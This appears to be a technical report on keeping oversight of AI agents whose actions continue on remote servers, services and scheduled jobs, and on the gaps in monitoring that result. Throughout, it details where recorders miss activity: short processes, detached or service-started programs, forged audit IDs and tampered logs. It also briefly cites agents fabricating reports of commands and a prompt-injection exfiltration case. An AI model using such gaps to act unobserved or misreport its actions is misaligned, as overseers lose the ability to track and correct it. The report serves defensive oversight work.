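# Keeping oversight of AI agent actions once execution leaves the monitored machine

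## How an agent's actions leave the machine that is being watched

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions on computers. Companies use agents to write and test software, clean data and run experiments, often unattended for hours. The overseer, the person or organisation responsible for what the agent does, usually starts by installing recording software on the computer where the agent's process runs, or in its container (a walled-off compartment of a computer, with its own files and processes). This report calls that computer or container the monitored machine.

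An agent on a monitored machine needs only one command to start a program on a server in another building, change files that a cloud company stores, or leave instructions for another computer to carry out overnight. The recording on the monitored machine captures the command but little or nothing of what happens elsewhere as a result. This has been a practical problem since July 2026, when agents being tested at the AI company OpenAI ran commands on the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

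### From a tool call to a process

A language model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic documents how this works in its coding agent, Claude Code. The harness sends the model the user's prompt and a description of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, the harness runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model replies again. This loop repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

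Anthropic's worked example is a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model runs `npm test` through Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, and the result lists three failures. In the second turn, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the last turn, it tells the user in one sentence that the tests pass.

To run `npm test`, the harness passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell asks the operating system to create a process, which is a running copy of a program with its own number, its own memory and a user account that fixes its permissions. That process can start others, as test runners commonly do, and by default they all run under the same account. When the command finishes, the harness collects the text it printed and passes only that text to the model.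 According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that its user could run at the terminal, including programs that connect to other computers.

An operator can intervene before the process starts. Claude Code supports hooks, which are pieces of code that run at fixed points in the agent's loop. A hook that runs before a tool can refuse the call, and the model then receives a rejection message instead of a result.

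### What a transcript holds and who reads it

The transcript is the agent's own record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the local disk, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent keeps a file of events for each session. For the test-fixing job above, the transcript would contain the command `npm test` and the list of three failures, but not the processes that the test runner started in between.

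When a conversation nears the model's context limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic suggests using a hook to archive the full transcript first. Agents can also hand subtasks to subagents, which work in separate conversations and return only a final summary. A reviewer who reads only the main conversation will therefore miss the subagents' tool calls and other intermediate work.

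A tool call also differs from the event it describes. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), which presents a system that combines agent records with operating-system records, warns that a shell command in a transcript does not prove that the corresponding process ran. Some overseers therefore add a second recording below the level of the agent. *AgentSpy* (2026), a thorough example, starts an isolated environment, runs the agent inside it, records each action at the operating-system level, and copies the resulting files out for analysis. The isolation also keeps the agent's actions from affecting the host computer.

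A monitor is a person, program or model that reviews such records and can raise an alert. For example, the monitor model in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, receives the user's task and the transcript so far, which contains the agent's messages, the name and arguments of each tool call, and the tools' results. It is instructed to judge whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for or would not want, such as moving money or weakening protections, and to treat reading and exploring as legitimate. OpenAI's monitors also read the model's reasoning where it is available, and examine sequences of activity as well as individual tool actions.

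Much of this review happens after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how frontier AI companies watch the agents they use internally. Monitor models read transcripts of actions that have already run and flag suspicious ones, and human reviewers then judge the flags and choose a response. GovAI wants companies to publish the lag between an attack and its detection, and the share of model outputs they monitor. OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the staff it pages for the most severe alerts can end the experiment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced an extension of offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

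Models do much of the reading because there are so many transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 percent, to Claude for a closer reading. This kind of search can find a connection only if the transcript contains some trace of it. If an agent starts a script on another server and the script contacts an outside address, that address appears in the transcript only if the script printed it or the agent had read the script.

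### The three boundary crossings

A boundary crossing is a point where an action that began on the monitored machine continues on a system that the monitor does not record. Better recording on the monitored machine does not move this point. Wong and Chen state that their system observes operating system activity only on the local machine. Methods for undoing actions also tend to work only there. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but these snapshots do not cover actions on databases, deployments or other remote systems.

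An agent's actions can leave the monitored machine in three ways, which differ in how much the agent can do outside it and how long the agent stays connected to the work.

A *remote shell* gives the agent a command line on another computer, usually through SSH (Secure Shell). A client program on the monitored machine opens an encrypted connection to a server program on the remote machine and authenticates, typically with a key. The remote machine then starts a shell under one of its own accounts, runs the agent's commands, and sends back their output. Because the commands run as processes on the remote machine, the monitored machine's process list shows only the SSH client, whether the agent lists a directory or reinstalls the server. Within the limits of the remote account, the agent can do about as much there as on the monitored machine.

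An agent that makes a *call to a service's API* gets no shell. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The agent's client sends a request that names an operation and carries a credential. The service's own software does the work and returns a status code, perhaps with some data. The agent can therefore do only what the service offers, though a single operation can be large ("delete this bucket"), and none of the execution is visible from the agent's machine. The most frequent call of this kind is to the model provider, which an agent with a hosted model calls on every turn, though people seldom think of this as leaving the machine. Wong and Chen note that such a call leaves local evidence of the client and the connection, but none of the provider's processes unless the provider supplies it. The same holds for a remote server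 that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Local records can establish that the agent called the tool, but not what the tool then did.

A *delegated job* is work that the agent hands to another machine, scheduler or agent, and that may run after the original session has ended. The agent submits a description of the work through a shell or an API and gets a receipt. The job is distinct because a scheduler (a program that decides when and where queued work runs) starts it later, without any connection to the agent's process, which may no longer exist by then. GitHub documents one signal that the agent's loop has ended and a separate, best-effort signal that the task is complete. An agent could emit both while a job it submitted was still waiting in a queue on another machine.

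One crossing can also lead to another. A script that the agent starts over SSH can call an API, and that call can queue a job. After the first crossing, none of this traffic needs to pass through the monitored machine.

### A dataset rebuild on three machines

In an invented but ordinary example, a user asks an agent on workstation H0 to rebuild a dataset after someone finds a fault in it. H0 is the monitored machine, and it records the transcript, every process with its full command line, every file change, and the destination and size of every network connection.

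The raw data is on a server, H1, along with a script, `clean.sh`. The agent opens an SSH session to H1 and runs the script, which prints that it has cleaned 412 files and exits without an error. The agent copies the cleaned files back to H0 and uploads them through a cloud storage service's API. Finally, it submits a batch job to run at 2 a.m. on a third machine, H2. The job will fetch the cleaned files from storage, assemble the finished dataset with a program already installed on H2, and write the result back to storage. It will run under a service account that belongs to no individual and that several teams share for their nightly work. The scheduler returns a job number. The agent tells the user that the rebuild is scheduled, and the session ends in the late afternoon.

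| Step | What H0's records show | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| SSH session to H1, run `clean.sh` | The text of the command; one SSH client process; an encrypted connection to H1; the printed line about 412 files and the exit code | The contents of `clean.sh`; the processes it started; the files it read, changed or deleted on H1; any connection from H1 to other systems |
| Upload to the storage service | The cleaned files as they stood on H0; the upload commands; a connection to the service; a success code for each file | Who else can read the uploaded files; who downloads them later; any processing that their arrival sets off |
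| Batch job for H2 | The job description; the submission command; the job number | Whether the job ran; which version of the program ran; what it read and wrote; whether it started further jobs |

The middle column mixes two kinds of evidence. H0's recorder captured the SSH client and the connection directly. The line about 412 files came from H1, and H0's records show only that the text arrived. A script that cleaned nothing could print the same line. Success codes and job numbers are also output from the remote system, stored on the local one.

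A hook on H0 could have refused the SSH command, but it would have had only the command's text to check, which includes the name `clean.sh` but not the script's contents. The second row also depends on an incidental choice by the agent. If the script on H1 had uploaded the files itself, H0's records would show no connection to the storage service, and the overseer might not learn that the service was involved.

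H1 and H2 may also keep logs of logins and processes, and the storage service may keep an audit log, a time-ordered record of who did what to which resource. The overseer must first be able to obtain these records, which depends on who runs the remote system. An audit log lists each action under a principal, the person or service on whose authority it takes place. For the night job, that principal is the shared account, so the log may not identify the user or the agent.

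### Who runs the far system

In the simplest case, the overseer administers the machine the agent connects to, and can install recording software on it ahead of time, read its logs without asking anyone, and end its processes. In the example, this is true of H1 and H2, which belong to the same organisation as H0. But a machine the overseer administers may still be unmonitored. If nobody installed a recorder on H1 before the agent connected, the agent has left the monitored environment just as it would have by connecting to a stranger's server, and the overseer can collect only what H1 logs by default.

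The storage service is an example of a different arrangement, in which another organisation runs the system and cooperates with the overseer. The overseer gets whatever records the operator chose to make, in the operator's format, for as long as the operator keeps them. The overseer can ask the operator to stop a job or take down a file, but relies on the operator to do it.

The remaining possibility is that the far system is unknown or compromised. An unknown system may be only an address in a connection log, with no operator whom the overseer can identify or reach. A compromised system may be one the overseer knows well. If an intruder or the agent itself gains administrator rights on H1, the overseer still owns the machine and can still read its logs, but the intruder or agent could have altered those logs. The overseer may not notice the compromise, and can go on treating H1 as a machine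 under administration for days after that stopped being true.

### Seven guarantees

A guarantee, for present purposes, is something the overseer can rely on about an action or its records, including when an agent or an intruder would prefer otherwise. There are seven to consider:

- Completeness means that the overseer knows whether any records are missing.
- Visibility means that a record of the action's effect exists somewhere the overseer can read it.
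- Causal linkage means that the overseer can connect an effect on the far system to the particular agent action that brought it about.
- Attribution means that the overseer can name the agent that acted and the principal on whose authority it did so.
- Data lineage means that the overseer can trace a piece of data back to the inputs and processes that produced it, and forward to the places where it went.
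- Integrity means that the overseer can show that a record is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
- The ability to stop means that the overseer can halt the work, including any part of it that already runs or waits on another machine.

One guarantee can hold without the others. Suppose an entry in H2's log records the shared service account deleting last year's dataset. The overseer has visibility of the deletion, but needs causal linkage to tell whether the agent's job caused it or another team's job under the same account did. If the agent's job caused it, attribution still requires finding out who authorised the agent to submit work under that account. Even after settling both points, the overseer could be unsure whether an earlier entry had been removed from the log, or whether someone with administrator rights on H2 had written the deletion entry by hand.

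## What the agent reports, what the machine shows and what neither records

To find out what happened on H1 and H2, an overseer has to start from H0's records. The SSH command leads to H1, the upload to the storage service, and the job number to H2. If H0's recorder misses the SSH client, the overseer has no reason to ask for H1's login records, and H1 may have deleted them by the time another clue turns up. The overseer therefore needs complete records from H0 first, because a gap there also hides activity on every machine after it.

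### Reported actions and observed effects

A reported action is a transcript entry that lists a command as having run. An observed effect is a process, file change or connection that the operating system or an attached recorder logged as it happened.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the plan an agent writes beforehand, the report it writes afterwards, and the log of the tool calls it executed. The plan and the report are prose, and nothing guarantees that either matches what happened. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, notes that an agent can claim to have run a command that it never ran. It also lists an audit log that the agent cannot write to among the open problems. The tool-call log is stronger evidence than the report, but it records nothing smaller than a single call.

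A single step in an agent's transcript can involve many network connections. In one run in *AgentSpy*, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. One step in the transcript is a short piece of code that looks up titles in Crossref, a registry of academic publications. The record of system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) shows that this step made 35 connections to Crossref for seven titles. Later the agent ran a script meant to search Google Scholar. The transcript shows the command and an error message, and the system-call record shows no connection to any host. The 35 Crossref connections were recorded directly, but the conclusion that the script contacted no host relies on the absence of a record, so it holds only if the recorder would have caught any connection.

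An ordinary crash can also make an agent's report differ from the effects of its actions. Suppose H0 restarts after the scheduler accepts the batch job but before the harness saves the job number. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a transcript reconstructed after a restart may omit such a call or show a request without an answer. The job would still run at 2 a.m., and an agent that resumed from that transcript might submit it again. That work's remedy is to log the dispatch of a call, its external effect and the saving of its result as separate events. If the third event is missing, the log shows where the record broke off.

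### AgentSight: model traffic and kernel events

An operating-system record has the opposite weakness to a transcript. It can show that a process opened a file without showing which tool call, if any, was responsible. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions runtime controls check, notes that a sensor in the kernel (the core of the operating system, which handles requests for files, processes and connections) does not by itself identify the tool call behind an operation. To identify it, someone has to match the operating-system record with the transcript.

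Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a system that does this matching from outside the agent. It relies on eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into the running kernel. The kernel checks each program for safety and then runs it whenever execution reaches a chosen point. AgentSight attaches such programs in two places:

- In the encryption library, at the functions that read and write data over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The agent's exchanges with its model pass through these functions as plain text, so AgentSight can copy the prompts and replies.
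- In the kernel, at the points where processes start, files open and connections begin. A filter keeps events from the agent's process and its descendants and discards the rest, which holds down the volume.

A correlation engine then links model replies to events in three ways. It follows the tree of processes back to the agent, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and compares file names, addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls. A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the sequence is suspicious.

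For the SSH step of the dataset rebuild, all three signals would agree. The model's reply contains the SSH command, a shell under the harness starts the client a moment later, and the client's arguments match the reply. AgentSight would also record the connection to H1, but it would not decrypt the session, because SSH does not use the TLS functions. The line about 412 files would still be just a report, because it would appear only as text in the model traffic.

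AgentSight's developers tried it on three cases. In the first, they told an agent to clone and build a C project whose README led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, which the correlation engine merged into 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high attack score. In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked in parallel, and the merged record of 3,153 events showed that some were waiting on each other's file locks.

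Across three tasks, Claude Code took an average of 2.9% longer with AgentSight running. Surveying a repository took 127.98 seconds without AgentSight and 132.33 seconds with it, an overhead of 3.4%. The overhead was 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times per condition and don't report how much the times varied. The difference for writing code was 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much, so the figures suggest that the overhead is small but don't establish an exact percentage.

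The case studies show that a joined record can expose an attack, but they do not measure how often the engine links an event to the wrong reply. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together definitively establish causation, which seems too strong. When several subagents run under one harness, one can start a process within half a second of a reply to another, and the processes of both descend from the same parent. Comparing arguments then identifies the right reply only if the two subagents' commands differ.

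### ExecWeave: when to leave a link out

Wong and Chen take a more cautious approach to this in their system, ExecWeave. They reason that a false link can do more damage than an admitted unknown, because it can lead people to blame one agent for what another did.

ExecWeave sorts evidence into four channels: reports from the agent or its framework, records from a gateway that model calls pass through, records from the program that runs the model, and observations from the operating system. It merges them into one graph but keeps each item's origin, so an analyst can always tell a reported event from an observed one.

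An optional component of ExecWeave links commands to processes. For each command in a tool call, it opens a time window that lasts three seconds by default and closes sooner if the call finishes or the next command begins. It then looks for processes that started in that window and whose program name or arguments fit the command, and makes a link only if it finds exactly one. If two subagents ran `npm test` at the same moment, each command would have two candidate processes, so both would stay unlinked. ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95 that reflects only the kind of match, and it doesn't use the score to break ties. It labels every link "inferred" and "non-causal".

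ExecWeave also grades the evidence for each finding:

| Grade | What supports the finding |
|---|---|
| A | A system call that the recorder attributed to a process, with a flag marking it as causal |
| B | A process that the recorder found by sampling, with the same flag |
| C | An event that occurred during the session without a known process behind it, or other support flagged as non-causal |
| D | An inference, including every command-to-process link |
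| U | Support that is missing or does not fit the other grades |

A finding takes the weakest grade among the items that support it. Suppose a system-call recorder on H0 shows the SSH client connecting to H1. The evidence that the client made the connection is grade A, but the evidence that the agent's tool call started the client is grade D, so the finding "the agent connected to H1" is also grade D. The grades describe the evidence, not the severity of the action, so a finding that the agent deleted a whole dataset could be grade D.

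The operating-system channel does not cover remote processes, whatever else the overseer learns about them. If H1's software passed along an identifier for the request, ExecWeave could match the records on both sides to the same request, but it would still mark the connection as non-causal and would not treat the remote process as observed. A claim about what `clean.sh` did on H1 based only on H0's records would get a U.

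The whole system was tested on one real run, in which agents built with the AutoGen framework used a model on the same machine. The recorder captured the framework's process and its connection to the model. All three references from agents to processes resolved to that one process, so the process number alone could not have distinguished the agents.

ExecWeave's portable recorder, the one that works on Windows, macOS and Linux, substantially slowed the workloads it was tested on. Wong and Chen timed three workloads that write files and start child processes, each with and without the recorder, and checked that both versions completed the same work. The median overhead was 408.8% on the shortest workload, which took 0.09 seconds without the recorder, 85.2% on the medium one (1.29 seconds) and 62.3% on the longest (4.12 seconds). These percentages are not comparable with AgentSight's 2.9%,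 because Wong and Chen's workloads contain no model calls. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so the time added by recording is a smaller share of its total running time. On the medium workload the recorder added about 1.1 seconds, roughly what AgentSight added to its 23-second coding task.

### Sampling and short-lived processes

The portable recorder takes periodic snapshots of the running processes and open connections. It misses any process that starts and ends between two snapshots.

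If the recorder takes a snapshot every T milliseconds, a process that starts at a random moment and lasts L milliseconds, with L shorter than T, has an L/T chance of being recorded. This is because it appears in a snapshot only if it starts within the L milliseconds before one. With a snapshot every 250 ms, a process that lasts 50 ms has a one in five chance. If a script starts a hundred such processes at unrelated moments, the recorder will list about twenty. If the script runs them back to back, each snapshot will contain exactly one, so the overseer will know that the machine was busy but not what four fifths of the processes were.

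How long a process runs also has little to do with how much it matters. In the dataset rebuild, the SSH client stays open until `clean.sh` finishes, so a sampling recorder on H0 will almost certainly record it. The recorder is most likely to miss the command that submits the batch job, which may finish in a fraction of a second but starts hours of work on another machine.

Wong and Chen measured this blind window. Their test program started a short-lived child process at a random point in the sampling cycle and kept its own record of the child's process number and lifetime. They then checked whether the recorder had listed the child. They repeated this 30 times for each combination of lifetime and sampling interval. The third column below adds L/T.

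| Median lifetime | Interval between snapshots | Predicted chance (L/T) | Caught in 30 runs | Measured chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 1.00 | 30 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.00) |
| 16.4 ms | 20 ms | 0.82 | 18 | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.75) |
| 36.2 ms | 50 ms | 0.72 | 17 | 0.57 (0.39 to 0.73) |
| 61.4 ms | 100 ms | 0.61 | 21 | 0.70 (0.52 to 0.83) |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 0.53 | 13 | 0.43 (0.27 to 0.61) |
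| 16.2 ms | 500 ms | 0.03 | 0 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.11) |

The simple formula fits all but one row. At the 20 ms setting it predicts 0.82, above the top of the measured range. Wong and Chen warn that scheduling delays can stretch the real interval beyond the configured one, and a real interval of about 27 ms would account for the result. An overseer can't assume, then, that a recorder set to 20 ms samples every 20 ms. The lifetimes also ran longer than intended, because starting and ending a program takes time. A child process set to sleep for 50 ms lasted 61 ms, which would raise its chance of appearing in a snapshot taken every 250 ms from one in five to about one in four.

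Recorders that respond to each event, as AgentSight does, have no sampling window, but they can lose records when their queue fills. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes this problem in Linux Audit, the recording system built into Linux. The kernel puts each record in a buffer, and a separate program writes the records to disk. If system calls arrive faster than that program can write, the buffer overflows and records are lost. *WOOTdroid* (2026) describes a similar fault in another Linux tracing mechanism, where new entries silently overwrite older ones, and notes that one missed connection can break the chain from a suspicious download to its destination. An eBPF tracer that other researchers built for Linux loses substantially fewer events under load. Sampling can miss short processes at any time, but a full buffer loses records when the machine is busiest, which may be when an agent is doing the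 most.

Claims of complete recording have limits. *AgentSpy* calls its evidence complete at the operating system boundary, and in its reliability analysis it collects that evidence through Linux Audit. It records only the agent's user account and process tree, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk of overflow. It also omits most calls on files that are already open, so the record shows that a program opened a file but not how much it read. *Agent-Warden* (2026), another kernel-level recorder, assumes that the kernel is trustworthy and claims coverage only within a defined scope. In the tests for *guardscope*, a kernel-level control covered less than its position in the system would allow, because coverage depended on which hooks the operator had installed.

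### How a missed process produces a wrong match

ExecWeave's rule protects against ambiguity only when the recorder has captured both candidates. Wong and Chen tested this with artificial event streams. When several processes fit, the rule made no link, while a rival rule that always picked the nearest process in time made false links. They then removed the true process from the stream and left one other that happened to fit. K(s) now had a single member, so ExecWeave linked the command to the wrong process, an error they call false uniqueness. On the same streams, a simpler rule that compared only the program's path did as well as the full rule, so the tests provide no evidence that more elaborate matching would help.

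In a simple case, two processes fit a command, only one of them is the true match, and the recorder catches each independently with probability p. ExecWeave makes a link only when the recorder catches exactly one of the two. The link is false if that one is the wrong process, which happens with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.2, the figure for the 50 ms process, a false link appears 16% of the time. A correct link is equally likely, so half of the links made in such cases are wrong.

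A somewhat better recorder can produce more false links. The false-link rate p(1 − p) rises to 25% at p = 0.5 and falls back to 16% only at p = 0.8. A poor recorder usually misses both processes, so the single-candidate rule makes few links of any kind. As the recorder improves, correct and false links increase equally, until it records both processes often enough that the rule regularly makes no link. An overseer who uses this rule with a sampling recorder should therefore treat a link as a lead to follow up, particularly if other agents on the machine run the same commands.

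### What a missing record shows

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) asks for each log to come with an explicit statement of its scope, for example that it lists every report a decision considered. Without such a statement, a missing record does not show that the item itself was missing. If two records contradict each other, or one is tied to the wrong source, the method marks the measurement as invalid and draws no conclusion about the system.

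Bayes' rule shows how strongly a missing record suggests that a process did not run. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the process ran, and the recorder would have caught it with probability p. If there is no record, the chance that it ran is (1 − p)/(2 − p). For a recorder that catches 99% of such processes, this is about 1%, so the missing record is strong evidence that the process did not run. For the sampling recorder with p = 0.2, it is 44%, so the overseer has learned very little. H0's recorder cannot catch a process on H1, so p is zero and the chance stays at 50%, even if H0's records are flawless.

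The right value of p depends on the kind of event and the recorder's state at the time. The same recorder may catch nearly every long-running process, one in five short ones, and nothing while its buffer is overflowing. A single figure for "log completeness" would hide these differences, so a statement of scope has to specify the types of event, the period and the machine.

### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and a second log

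One way to make some gaps visible is to number the records. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating systems of many agents, places recording components at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Each component numbers its entries in order and links each entry cryptographically to the one before. If entries 56 and 58 exist but 57 does not, the overseer knows that entry 57 existed and is now missing.

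Numbering reveals the loss only of records that received a number. A process that starts and ends between two snapshots never gets one, so the entries on either side of it are consecutive. When a full buffer drops records, the loss leaves a gap if the recorder numbers events as they occur, but not if it assigns numbers later, when it writes to disk. *HANSARD* similarly limits its guarantee to channels that pass through a recording component.

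Sequence numbers also can't be used to tell whether a log is missing its final entries. If the last entry is number 58, either the agent or the recorder may have stopped there. A heartbeat is a short message that the recorder sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. If it sends one every ten seconds, the overseer learns of a crash within a little over ten seconds. If each heartbeat includes the latest sequence number, the overseer can also tell whether the final entries arrived. But a recorder can keep sending heartbeats after one of its hooks has stopped working. An operator can check for this by starting a harmless process at known times and seeing whether it appears in the log. Wong and Chen's blind-window experiment used the same idea, and an operator could repeat it on a live machine to estimate p.

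An independent second log can reveal losses that the first log gives no sign of. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes such a check for an agent that diagnoses database faults and keeps a structured record of its steps. Three separate recorders capture the messages to its MCP tools, its shell commands and the file changes in its working directories, and they write to logs that the agent cannot modify. After each session, a script looks for entries that appear only in the agent's record or only in the logs, compares the tool names and inputs of the rest, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent's record describes a search in the Montreal region, but the actual request named Ashburn.

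Vispute and Kadam treat unmatched entries as a sign of hidden or fabricated actions, but a dropped record produces the same mismatch. If a command in the agent's record is missing from the shell log, either the agent never ran it or the shell recorder lost it. The overseer needs an estimate of the recorder's reliability to judge which is more likely.

Comparing two logs can give an estimate of how many actions both missed, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose log A has 90 actions, log B has 80, and 72 appear in both. Log B recorded 72 of the 90 actions in log A, or 80%. If it recorded 80% of all actions, its 80 entries imply a total of 100. The two logs together contain 98 different actions, so about two are missing from both.

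The estimate assumes that the two logs miss events independently, but logs on the same machine often don't. Two sampling recorders both tend to miss short processes, and two recorders that read from the same kernel buffer lose the same events. These shared failures raise the overlap between the logs, which makes the estimate too low. The extreme case is work on another machine. If `clean.sh` starts a thousand processes on H1, both of H0's logs will miss all of them, match on everything else, and give an estimate of zero missing actions. Only a record made on H1 could correct that estimate.

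### Monitoring coverage inside AI companies

Even when a record exists, an overseer needs to know whether a monitor read it, and little public information exists on this. GovAI found in 2026 that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about offline monitoring of the agents they use internally, and that outsiders could not judge from this how effective the monitoring was overall. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones get past later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence of effectiveness if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI also wants companies to report the share of outputs they monitor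 in each type of deployment.

Separate figures are useful because monitoring can cover 99.9% of one category of work and none of another. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its monitoring. Yet the company's monitors missed the July attack on Hugging Face because the ones that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. An outside evaluator found that Anthropic's internal monitoring omitted agents other than Claude Code and missed all calls by subagents.

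Reading a high share of transcripts doesn't show how much agent activity is missing from them, and even a monitor that reads every line has no access to that missing activity. Charnock and colleagues report that, in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, roughly 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset or runs had ended early.

The broadest outside assessment is the *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitoring at these companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

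## Records kept on remote hosts and by service providers

To find out what `clean.sh` did, the overseer needs records made on H1. Most servers and cloud services keep some records by default. These tend to show who logged in and who created or deleted a resource, but usually omit what happened to the data, which is what the overseer of a dataset rebuild most needs to know.

### Login records and the Linux audit system

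When the agent connects to H1, the SSH server records the time, the account, the source address and port, and usually the fingerprint (a short hash) of the key. The fingerprint identifies only the key, so if the agent logs in with its user's own key, H1's record looks the same as if the user had logged in.

Two numbers in Linux's audit system let an analyst follow a login through the processes it starts, as Red Hat engineer Steve Grubb explained on the Linux audit mailing list. The login user ID (`auid`) identifies the account through which someone entered the machine, and it should stay the same for the whole session. The session ID (`ses`) is new for each login, and every process in the session inherits it, so an analyst can separate two simultaneous logins to one account. Grubb was answering a question about a user named Joe (user ID 1814) who switches to an application account (ID 1776).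 Joe's later commands run with the permissions of 1776 but keep 1814 as their login user ID.

H1 will record the programs that `clean.sh` ran only if an administrator has added a rule for the system call that starts a program. Each entry then includes the program, its arguments and both IDs. The rule doesn't cover work that the shell does itself. For example, the line `> raw.csv` in a script empties a file without starting a program, so only a separate rule on the file would record it. If the agent pipes code from H0 into an interpreter on H1, H1's entry may show only `python3 -`, and the code itself will be in H0's records, if anywhere.

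The login user ID also depends on one line of configuration, which loads a module called `pam_loginuid` to set the ID at login. According to Linux-PAM's *PAM_LOGINUID(8)*, administrators should use the module only for programs that users log in through, such as the SSH server, and not for `su` or `sudo`, where it would overwrite the original ID with the new account's. Without the module, audit entries have the login user ID 4294967295, which means "unset". Grubb (2012), in *Linux Audit Framework question*, suspected this fault when a user reported that file changes made after a switch to root could no longer be traced to anyone. Red Hat's *auid doesn't display user id while connected via ssh* shows the same number in entries recorded after an SSH login followed by `sudo`. An overseer can check H1 for this problem in a minute by logging in and reading the ID, and should do so before an agent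 needs the machine.

### Second hops, shared accounts and detached processes

Suppose `clean.sh` opens an SSH connection from H1 to another server, H3. H3 assigns its own login user ID and session ID, and its login record gives H1's address as the source. Each machine numbers its own sessions, so session 14 on H1 is unrelated to session 14 on H3. To trace the H3 session back to the agent, the overseer has to find the SSH client in H1's process records, read its session ID, and look up the H1 login with that ID. If H1 did not record program starts, anyone logged in to H1 at the time could have opened the connection.

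When several people and agents log in to one shared account, they all get the same login user ID. The session ID still separates their logins, and the key fingerprint can distinguish the users if each has their own key. If they share a key too, the source address may be the only way to distinguish them. Grubb advises forbidding direct root logins because several administrators share that account.

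An agent can also start a program on H1 that keeps running after the SSH session closes, for example with the `nohup` command. When the program's parent exits, the kernel assigns it a new parent, usually process 1, and the process tree no longer leads back to the login. The program keeps the login user ID and session ID it inherited at the start, so these audit IDs are a more reliable way to trace it to the login.

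Those IDs are lost if the agent asks the service manager to start the program instead. On most Linux systems the service manager is process 1, and a program it starts does not descend from the agent's session, so it does not inherit the IDs. In the forum post *daemon auditd uid root auid unset ses unset*, a user switched to root and restarted a service, and the audit entry listed process 1, the root account, and "unset" for both IDs. A rule that logs each use of the service manager's command-line tool would record the user's ID with the request, but someone would still have to match the request to the service.

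A process can also replace an unset login user ID with a false one. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, a process needs no permission to set this ID while it is unset. A program started by the service manager could therefore give itself another user's ID, and its later log entries would point to that person.

### Recording a session at a jump host

Many organisations let SSH connections into their network only through a jump host, a machine that can forward them to the servers behind it or refuse them. If the jump host only forwards encrypted traffic, it can record less of what agents do than H0 can. AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging* states that logging is unavailable for SSH connections through Amazon's Session Manager because the service acts only as a tunnel.

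Teleport, a product that controls and records access to servers, offers two ways around this. According to Teleport's *Session Recording*, it records by default on the destination server, where the traffic is already decrypted. Alternatively, the jump host, which Teleport calls a proxy, can decrypt and record the traffic. The proxy accepts the client's connection with a certificate that the client trusts, opens another connection to the server, and copies data between the two. Teleport considers this less secure, partly because an attacker with physical access to the proxy could read decrypted traffic and client keys from its memory. However, recording on the proxy has an advantage for overseeing agents, because an agent that gains administrator rights on H1 can interfere with a recorder there, but those rights give it no access to the proxy.

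In either place, a basic recording of an SSH session contains what the terminal displayed. For `clean.sh`, that is the line about 412 files, which is already in H0's transcript. A terminal recording is much more informative about a person, whose screen output isn't otherwise saved, than about an agent, whose harness stores all the output it receives. It does give the overseer a backup if the transcript is lost.

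The event log that accompanies the recordings may be more useful. Teleport's *Audit Events and Records* includes a sample entry for the start of a session, with the person's Teleport user name, the account they used on the server (in the sample, root), both network addresses, the time, and a session ID that opens the recording. Because the entry includes both names, reviewers can tell apart two people who share the root account. Teleport also logs single remote commands with their exit codes, and file copies with their path, size and direction. Such entries would have listed the cleaned files that the agent copied from H1 back to H0.

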